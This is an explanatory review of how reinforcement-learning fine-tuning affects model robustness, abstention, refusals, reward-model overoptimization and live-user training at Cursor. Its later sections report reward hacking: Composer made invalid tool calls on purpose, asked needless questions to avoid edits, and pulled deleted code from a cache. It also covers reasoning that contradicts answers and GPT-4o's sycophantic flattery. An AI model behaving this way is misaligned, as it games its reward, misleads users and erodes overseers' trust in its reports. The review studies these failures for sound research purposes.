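A false cue is harder to ignore than an unrelated task because it relates to the question. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about counting and spatial relations in images. They tested checkpoints throughout training on five benchmarks. Some test prompts included a caption that supported a wrong answer, and others made the model continue from a wrong first step of reasoning.

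During training, accuracy rose on ordinary prompts and on both kinds of misleading prompt, but wrong captions still caused large drops in the trained model's accuracy.

The models' reasoning became less consistent with their answers. For example, a model might reason that a chair is to the left of a table and then select "right". Zhao and colleagues had another language model judge whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. As training went on, the share of responses with correct and matching reasoning fell further behind accuracy, even on ordinary prompts. The judgements look fairly reliable, since three judge models all agreed on 89–94% of responses in a related test. They measure only whether the text is consistent, not how the model reached its answer.

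Developers may read a model's reasoning to check for problems during continued training. They could not tell from rising accuracy that the reasoning had become less informative.

The researchers then altered 40% of the prompts during training, excluding a small set of geometry problems. They added true captions, false captions, true first steps and false first steps in equal numbers. Using only false captions could have taught the model to reject every caption without looking at the image.

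Training on these prompts brought accuracy with false captions close to accuracy on ordinary prompts. It helped less with false first steps, possibly because models strongly tend to continue reasoning that appears to be their own. The match between reasoning and answers kept getting worse.

Rewarding the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed improved the match between the two. But when the researchers combined this reward with the altered prompts, the model learned to just follow the true hints. By copying a true caption, the model can easily produce a correct answer with matching reasoning and earn the full reward without learning to recognize false captions. None of these methods reliably repaired both accuracy and agreement.

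The differences between training mixtures are also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the random seed sometimes had a larger effect than changing the data.

### Questions with no answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested whether models still recognize problems that can't be solved because information is missing, after reinforcement learning on about 40,000 ordinary maths problems. For example, a problem might give the average of the numbers left after one is removed from a list, but not the length of the list. The right response is to say that the problem can't be solved.

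Four models were told to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, all four did so less often on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate, for example, fell from 30% to 8% on maths word problems with no answer. The count includes only that exact phrase, so it may miss some responses that explain in other words why a problem can't be solved.

A simple explanation is that the reward favors guessing when every training problem has an answer. "I don't know" always earns 0, while even a guess that is unlikely to be right sometimes earns 1.

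The researchers changed this by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding "I don't know" on those. The table gives the results after ordinary training, then after training with the 10% mixture:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable maths (%) | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy on competition maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
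| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

A small share of unanswerable problems is enough only if the model can learn to spot them. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and p the chance that the model solves it if it does have an answer:

expected reward for abstaining = q

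expected reward for answering = (1 − q) · p

If a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, q is 10% for every problem, and abstaining gives a higher expected reward only when p is below about 11%. The three larger models abstained on unanswerable maths problems far more often than this would suggest, while their accuracy on easier maths problems fell by no more than 5 points. They must have learned to distinguish unanswerable problems from answerable ones to some extent.

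On maths, the smallest model abstained about 90% of the time with the 30% mixture but barely changed with the 10% mixture, possibly because it produced "I don't know" too rarely at first for the reward to reinforce it.

The results on factual questions are less convincing. Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, and all their answerable questions were in maths. A model that abstains on 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also abstain on answerable ones. The drop in competition maths is also hard to interpret, because the test has only 40 problems. The smallest model lost 10 points there while hardly learning to abstain on maths, so excessive caution can't explain its loss.

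An option to abstain doesn't help much if the model doesn't detect a problem with the prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave five released vision-language models, all trained with reinforcement learning, an "I'm not sure" option. When the captions were false, each model chose it less than 10% of the time on average, and accuracy fell slightly. They didn't run this test on the original Qwen model, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning made the models less likely to abstain.

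### Harmful requests after harmless training

Developers also want a model to keep refusing harmful requests after they train it on something unrelated, such as maths. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, conclude that RLVR on maths or code preserves safety. They gave models 1,418 unsafe prompts before and after training, and a classifier judged whether each response was harmful. Combining their five sets of prompts gives these rates of harmful responses, in percent:

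| Starting model | RLVR training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, GRPO | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Maths, REINFORCE++ | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Maths | 9.8 | 13.8 |

The average change is a fall of 3.2 points, which matches the paper's pooled result. But the whole fall comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist model that gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before training. The other four comparisons all show rises, averaging 2.4 points.

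The model with the best safeguards had the largest of those rises. On the biggest set, of 1,000 prompts, the 32-billion-parameter assistant's rate of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too large a change to be explained by the choice of prompts. The paper's statistical test can't detect this because it only checks whether harm increased on average across all the models.

Confused or irrelevant responses count as harmless, so the specialist maths model may have given fewer harmful responses without refusing more often. Every test prompt used a minimal format that asked for step-by-step thinking, and an assistant might refuse more often in its normal chat format.

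Cho and colleagues also offer a proof that safety is unaffected if success on the task is statistically independent of safety. If the two are related, they prove a limit on the change:

change in the rate of safe responses ≤ √χ²(new ‖ start)

Here χ² is another measure of the distance between two policies. The limit can be too loose to be useful. If a model that is right half the time becomes right every time by doubling the probability of each correct answer, χ² is 1, and the limit allows the rate of safe responses to change by 100 percentage points. The proof also treats each prompt separately, although the model uses the same weights for all of them.

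There is therefore no sound evidence here that refusals survive reinforcement learning on harmless tasks. The results for general-purpose models suggest a small loss. Two models trained by SFT from the same 32-billion-parameter assistant showed a far larger one, giving harmful responses 25.0% and 44.1% of the time. The loss from reinforcement learning may not always be small, since GRPO on maths removed most of a 7-billion-parameter model's safety score in Jin and colleagues' experiment. A developer would need to retest refusals after each update, using the model's normal prompt format.

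### Narrower outputs and longer reasoning

The best-supported explanation for the failures on unanswerable questions is that training did not reward abstaining. Changing the reward and the training problems changed how models responded. The explanations for the other failures have weaker support.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses, which also makes new tasks harder to learn. The model might then lack an alternative response when a prompt is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues found that entropy over the answer options fell throughout training. But training on altered prompts reduced entropy further on prompts with false captions while making the model more accurate on them, so lower entropy isn't harmful in itself.

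Low entropy on an ordinary prompt also didn't predict that a false caption would change the answer. In four of the five released models, questions with lower entropy were somewhat more likely to stay correct, and in the fifth there was almost no relationship.

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of narrowing in *Beyond Correctness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR and sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths problems. Average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 76.2%, but the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common answer, fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. Voting corrects fewer mistakes if a model keeps making the same ones. That drop is well within the noise, though, and voting accuracy rose on two harder tests. Lee and colleagues also didn't reword the problems, so the study provides little evidence about altered prompts.

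Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that RLVR teaches a model to keep reasoning, so it also keeps working on an irrelevant task, but they didn't test this. Their results for other models suggest that long reasoning isn't necessary for the failure. When the prompt contained a plain instruction to do something else, with no problem to work through, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 89.2% to below 1%, and its average response length fell from 941 tokens to 542.

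Long reasoning doesn't always lead to collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 99.0% on clean knowledge questions and 85–90% with planted tasks. These models differ in far more than their reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison why Claude held up better. Limiting both OLMo-2 checkpoints to the same response length would be a more direct test. If the checkpoint after RLVR still did worse, longer reasoning couldn't be the whole explanation.

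## Reward models that go out of date

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but it can't tell whether a summary is clear or a piece of advice is tactful. For tasks like these, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The usual link between its scores and their choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

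probability that people prefer response a to response b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

R is the reward model's score. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that an older policy wrote to old prompts. These comparisons go out of date as training continues, because each update moves the policy toward responses that nobody has compared, and users bring prompts that the comparisons don't include. A frozen policy avoids the problem because it doesn't train on the reward model's scores.

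Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how far off the average reward can be:

average reward error ≤ C(prompts) × C(policy) × √(mean squared error on the old data)

C(prompts) is the square root of the average of (new share ÷ old share)², taken over the old prompts. C(policy) is the same calculation for responses, using the prompt where the policy has changed most. Suppose freelancers asked 10% of a tax assistant's questions when people made the comparisons and now ask half of them. C(prompts) is then about 1.67. If long answers have also gone from 10% of responses to 90% on every prompt, C(policy) is about 2.85. A reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on its old data, on a scale from 0 to 1, could now be off by as much as 0.47 on average, though this is a worst case and the actual error may be far smaller.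 If the old data contained no questions from freelancers, C(prompts) would be infinite and the formula would give no finite limit on the error.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Random errors in a reward mostly slow learning, but a reward model's errors can all push training in the same direction. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, training makes answers longer, and the learned reward keeps rising after the extra length stops helping the reader. Researchers call this overoptimization.

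*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) introduced the standard experiment on this subject. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model takes their place. A smaller reward model learns from the gold model's choices, and the policy trains on the smaller model's scores. As it does, those scores keep climbing while the gold model's scores level off or fall. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) cites the earlier paper's findings that larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem, while the size of the policy didn't change the shape of the curve.

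In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the scores of a reward model fitted to 3,000 comparisons. After more than 600 steps, the learned score was about 0.7 standard deviations above the gold score. By then, a typical response had about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. Removing all of this formatting, and nothing else, lowered the learned score by nearly half a standard deviation.

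Overoptimization doesn't always appear, at least in short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as the judge and adjusted the judge's stated confidence before training to match how often it was right. During 100 steps of training another 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below that model's true accuracy, with no upward trend. But these answers could be checked against a key, so they were easier to judge than style or tact.

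### Why more old data may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited comparisons of the old policy's responses can leave a reward model wrong about the new policy's responses. They assume that the reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, so it has to make errors somewhere. Fitting it to old data pushes those errors onto responses that the old policy rarely wrote, which may be the ones the new policy writes most often.

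Suppose the tax assistant writes both brief and long answers. Between two brief answers, people prefer the longer one 80% of the time because it explains more. Between two long answers, they prefer the longer one only 20% of the time. Between a brief answer and a long one, they are evenly split. Suppose also that the reward model can learn only one number, the chance that people prefer the longer answer.

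The old policy writes brief answers 90% of the time, so 81% of pairs contain two brief answers, 18% contain one of each and 1% contain two long ones. The best single number is:

0.81 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.74

The reward model therefore favours length, and training on it produces a policy that writes long answers 90% of the time. For that policy, the best number is:

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.26

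The reward should now favour shorter answers. Another million comparisons from the old policy would only bring the estimate closer to 0.74.

A reward model that assigned one score to all brief answers and another to all long ones wouldn't have this problem, because the old data contains some of both. Real reward models have millions or billions of parameters, so their errors may be due less to excessive simplicity than to training on too few examples of rare responses. In that case more old data would help, which fits the finding that larger training sets reduce overoptimization. Both causes can be present at once, and the rising score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

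### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model without asking people for anything new. They refit it to the same comparisons but count each pair according to how likely the new policy would be to produce it. With a and b for the two responses, the importance weight of a pair is:

weight = [π_new(a) × π_new(b)] ÷ [π_old(a) × π_old(b)]

In the example, a brief answer is 1/9 as likely as before (0.1 ÷ 0.9), and a long one is 9 times as likely.

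| Pair | Share of old data | Weight | Share after weighting | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two brief answers | 81% | 1/81 | 1% | 80% |
| One of each | 18% | 1 | 18% | 50% |
| Two long answers | 1% | 81 | 81% | 20% |

The weighted data has the new policy's mix of pairs, so the refitted number is 0.26, as it should be.

But the result now depends on very few comparisons. Out of 1,000 pairs, about ten contain two long answers, and those ten carry 81% of the weight. If people happened to prefer the longer answer in four of them instead of the expected two, the estimate would rise from 0.26 to 0.42. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted pairs are equivalent to about 15 equally weighted ones. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and its sampling term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons.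 Raising the largest weight from 1 to 81 would therefore require 6,561 times as many comparisons to keep that term unchanged.

The problem is far worse with real text, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes every token of a 106-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 176 times as likely. A pair of such responses would have a weight of about 31,000.

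To keep the estimate stable, the researchers flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. This also removes most of the correction, because it brings even extreme weights close to 1. A weight of 31,000 becomes about 1.01, and a pair that the new policy is e^100 times less likely to write keeps about 90% of its normal weight.

### What the correction achieved

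The researchers first tried full weights on a toy problem, with a reward model too small to fit the true reward. Ordinary training raised the true reward for a while and then lowered it. When the researchers refit the reward model twice during training, the policy came close to the best possible result.

The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of responses. The policies were trained either to summarize Reddit posts or to answer short chatbot requests. In the corrected version, the reward model was refitted after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The 6.9B model was trained with GRPO and the others with PPO.

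| Task and policy | Before RL | Fixed reward model | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

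Every policy ended well above its frozen starting point even with a fixed reward model, so overoptimization limited the gain from training but didn't cancel it. Refitting the reward model added 7 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 on chat. The first row is an average of three runs, and every other row comes from a single run.

It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. At each refit, the method also changed the KL penalty to keep the policy near its latest version instead of the original one. In a single-run test on summaries, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, from simply retraining the reward model, or from chance. A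 refit with all weights equal to 1 would help separate these, but the ablations don't include one.

The method also can't correct for new prompts. A prompt's frequency appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the full weight, so it cancels out. Ackermann and colleagues assume that users send the same mix of prompts throughout. A developer could multiply in a second ratio to count freelancers' questions five times as heavily, but weighting can't add a type of question that the old data lacks. The weight also assumes that preferences stay the same. If the company changes its standards for a good answer, the old comparisons are wrong and need new labels.

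### Collecting new comparisons each round

The more expensive option is to collect human comparisons of the new policy's responses, train a new reward model and repeat. Wolf and colleagues tested this procedure, iterated RLHF, over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some tests, 160 million. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

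The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Choice at each round | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | The newest set, all sets so far, or a fixed-size sample from all of them |
| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model, an average of the models' scores, their lowest score, or one model with averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The previous round's policy, a blend, or the original SFT model |

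Overoptimization declined from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats, and it eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept gold scores above zero at similar divergences, regardless of which comparisons their reward models were trained on. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all still showed some overoptimization. The first-round collapse was severe partly because the KL penalty was only 0.0001, which barely constrained the policy.

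Keeping all the comparisons worked best, but this may be because the reward model had more data by round four (4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000), not because old comparisons are valuable in themselves. Using only the newest 1,000 also gave much better results than the first round, which had the same amount of data. That is fairly good evidence that fresh comparisons help, and it avoids the doubt about the weights in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments.

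Combining several small reward models, with 160 million parameters each, added little. Using their average or lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data. Running several reward models at once also slows training and uses more memory.

The starting point matters most for a model that keeps receiving updates. Restarting from the SFT model every round was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had overoptimized. Their average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four, even with a new reward model. The researchers attribute this to falling entropy.

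Blending was a compromise:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous result

Here each term is a model's weights, and η sets how much of the last round's training to keep. Blended policies improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward models, but the worst overoptimized runs didn't recover.

Restarting removes bad habits before they can build up, while the comparisons and the reward model preserve what was learned in earlier rounds. But the best method in this study is therefore closer to periodic retraining from a fixed base, with better rewards each time, than to continuous updating of one policy. A company that restarted its live model this way would lose anything the policy had learned before and didn't relearn from the reward model and the new training prompts.

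The study drew all its prompts from separate parts of one dataset, AlpacaFarm, and used the same gold model to judge every round. The results therefore show how to keep up with a changing policy, but not whether three rounds would be enough if users' questions or preferences also kept changing.

Repeated rounds of RLHF are also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction, because each reward model changes the responses that the next one scores. The known proof of convergence requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in those responses, and policy training generally doesn't meet that condition.

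### Keeping or replacing a reward model

Wang and colleagues took three partly trained policies and compared continuing with the old reward model to switching to one of three better ones, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons instead of 3,000. In all nine combinations, switching raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the learned and gold scores within 20 to 30 steps. The model trained on 80,000 comparisons narrowed the gap most. The three replacements still ranked in the same order after 200 steps.

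These replacements were trained on more data, so the result supports using a better reward model but doesn't isolate the benefit of a more recent one. The prompts also didn't shift. Even with the better reward models, the policies used more formatting and wrote longer responses after every switch.

The researchers could predict such side effects before training. For any feature of a response, such as its length:

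expected change in the feature ∝ covariance of the feature with (new score − old score)

The covariance compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose four answers contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 list items, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The covariance between the number of list items and the score change is +0.5, so the policy should write more list items. A developer needs only about 16 responses per prompt and a score for each from both reward models. Across the three real replacements, this calculation correctly predicted all seven changes whose expected direction was the same for every starting policy.

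Predicting quality was harder. Wang and colleagues also made artificial reward models with altered preferences for headers, lists and summaries. The same calculation ranked six of them almost perfectly by how much they widened the gap between learned and gold scores over the first 20 to 30 steps (rank correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the order had largely reversed (−0.77). A short trial of a new reward model can therefore lead to the wrong choice, although this didn't happen with the real replacements.

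### Prompts the reward model hasn't seen

Developers who can choose their training prompts often avoid ones that are new to the reward model. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, prompts from outside the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers used only prompts from that data and left out maths and competitive programming, where programs give more reliable rewards. In an early experiment, including maths prompts had lowered the score on a competition maths test by 2%. Larger reward models, such as those with 72 billion parameters, were more robust to unfamiliar responses.

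A company training on live traffic can't restrict what people ask. It could skip training on prompts that look unfamiliar, but then the model wouldn't learn from the new kinds of questions people have started asking.

A reward model that separates preferred from rejected responses well in a stored dataset may still have trouble scoring new responses during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, used an existing reward model to score the preferred and rejected responses in several datasets. The average difference between the two scores was largest for HelpSteer3, but the reward model had trouble scoring responses consistently when a policy trained on HelpSteer3's prompts. The paper attributes this to the dataset's broader and more complex instructions, and the released model was trained on prompts from another dataset.

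Better reward models can reduce the loss in performance on new prompts. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate features that matter for quality from those that only correlate with it. On unfamiliar maths benchmarks, the model picked the better of two answers 85.6% of the time, 2.6% more than the next best method. Policies trained with it gained less, with accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks averaging 1.1% higher than for policies trained with the baseline reward models. The paper tests one reward model on new questions and does not refit it as the questions change.

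A developer can test whether the change in policy or the change in prompts is lowering the reward model's accuracy. The original model and the current one each write pairs of responses to a sample of old prompts and a sample of new ones, and people choose the better response in each pair. If the reward model's accuracy falls on the current model's responses to old prompts, the policy has moved too far. If it falls on the original model's responses to new prompts, the change in prompts is the cause, and neither importance weights nor a restart from the base policy will fix it. With 200 pairs in each of the four groups and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but not a gradual one.

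## Updating on feedback from live users

Live feedback avoids both causes of an out-of-date reward model, because today's users react to the current model's answers to today's prompts. But users rarely grade answers, so the developer has to derive a reward from whether they accept an answer, delete it, complain or move on. Most public evidence on how this works at scale comes from companies describing their own products. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in language models, has given an unusually detailed account.

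### When Cursor Tab should stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer can press Tab to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that wrong suggestions are distracting, and that sometimes even a perfect model couldn't predict what the programmer will do next. The model therefore also has to learn when not to make a suggestion.

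In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then:

expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold the rest. In general, a reward of a for acceptance and a penalty of b for rejection set the threshold at b ÷ (a + b). Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise it to 40%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

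In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, filtered its suggestions with a separate small model, which used 11 features, such as the programming language, to score each suggestion and blocked those below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold some suggestions. An advantage of a separate filter is that a developer can keep updating it as inputs drift while the main model stays frozen.

Cursor's Tab gets only one reaction to each suggestion, so it can't compare a group of responses as GRPO does. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simple method that weights each action by its own reward. This method needs on-policy data, so Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

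The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous Tab model, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new model would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing unwanted suggestions. Fewer interruptions are valuable to users, but this result is weak evidence that Tab could now help in situations where it used to fail.

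The same reward could help when inputs change. If a new programming library comes out and Tab's suggestions for it are poor, users will reject them and training will teach Tab to stay silent, whereas a frozen model would keep making bad suggestions. But staying silent always gets a reward of 0, whether or not the user would have accepted a suggestion, so a model that has stopped making suggestions about the library gets little evidence that it should start again.

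Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which probably limits this problem. If 0.1% of those requests involved the new library and Tab still made a suggestion in 1% of those cases, Cursor would get 4,000 reactions a day to learn from. At the same rates, a product with 400,000 requests a day would get four.

### A new Composer checkpoint every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands to complete tasks that take many steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main reinforcement learning, which takes place in simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe an additional stage that uses real sessions. They argue that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not. The simulated computer may also be imperfect, since Cursor's Federico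 Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that it is running in a fake environment.

The live cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, producing billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software converts their reactions into rewards.
3. Training uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
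5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so the training data stays on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is still noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

They tested the method on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The A/B test gave these results:

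| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements. The post gives no margins of error or sample sizes, and it doesn't specify whether the control group used the original Composer 1.5 or a later checkpoint. It also doesn't list everything that goes into the reward. If the reward included kept edits and satisfied replies, the test shows that training raised the measures it was optimizing, which is weaker evidence than a gain on an independent measure of code quality.

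Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor calculates two similar measures. The "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The other measure is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from the user's next messages. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error report as a bad one. Both measures can miss problems, because some users keep code they haven't read and others give up without replying.

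### Testing a checkpoint before release

Cursor's main release test is CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. Naman Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (2026) that the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives a realistic prompt and a known solution. The prompts are short and often ambiguous. Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic, because some changes score well with an automatic grader but make the product worse to use.

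Offline tests can't detect every regression that matters. If 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative change of 3.13% would move that figure by about 0.3 percentage points. Detecting that change with 80% probability would take about 142,000 conversations in each group. An offline suite with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a loss of the same size.

Frequent releases also make it easier for a slow decline to build up unnoticed. At one checkpoint every five hours, 100 updates take only about three weeks. A developer can guard against this by also comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older one.

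That comparison has to use the same version of the test. Cursor refreshes CursorBench every few months to match what developers ask for, and warns that scores are comparable only within a version. Composer 2 scored 61.3% in the technical report and 52.2% on CursorBench 3.1, which has harder problems. Someone who compared the two figures might think the model had become much worse. Keeping the old suite as well as the new one would let a developer measure forgetting and progress separately.

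### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues say that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training because the model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that collects and scores the data. They report two cases.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose in tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating the invalid calls as negative examples. The post doesn't explain how the company discovered the problem.

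A model can learn a behaviour from examples that never entered training, probably because the probabilities of its outputs must sum to one. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. The lost probability has to go to other outputs, and a broken tool call was one of the few that training never made less likely.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring. Cursor then changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate, but the post doesn't give the new formula.

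Tab's rewards show how this can happen. If an edit earns 0.75 when the user keeps it and −0.25 when they don't, while a question earns 0, the model does better by asking whenever the chance of success is below 25%. An autocomplete tool is meant to stay silent in those cases, but an agent that held back would be avoiding the hard tasks people most want help with. A penalty of 0.1 for each question would lower the threshold to 15%. Without a penalty, the model would also ask more questions as users brought harder tasks, even if its ability to do them had not declined.

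Composer developed other unwanted habits in simulated training. Cursor reports that the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times used no tool except the terminal. The company monitors training for such habits and adds rewards to discourage them.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, where a model that exploits the scorer gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done, and they react when the agent doesn't help. Each attempted hack therefore acts as a bug report, and if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better.

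The argument is strongest for failures that users see right away, such as an agent that asks questions and never edits anything. But users can react only to what they notice. If Composer writes code that runs correctly but has a hidden security flaw, the user may keep it and move on, and both reactions count in the edit's favour. If someone discovers the flaw six months later, it is too late to affect the reward for that edit.

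Cursor's cases also show that users' reactions aren't enough by themselves to correct a model's behaviour. The system discarded the examples that contained evidence of the broken tool calls. The company credits its monitoring for catching the clarifying questions, and the reward function kept favouring them until someone changed the function.

Developers can sometimes catch cheating in simulated tasks without live users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor found these tricks with automated monitoring tools. Live users and monitoring catch different problems, so a developer has good reason to use both.

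### The GPT-4o update

A bigger difficulty arises when users like the behaviour that causes the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

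This GPT-4o update was a discrete release rather than part of a continuous process. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, each with new post-training and a review before launch. The case is still relevant because user feedback was one of the rewards used in training.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the problem worse. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and the changes were made together, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

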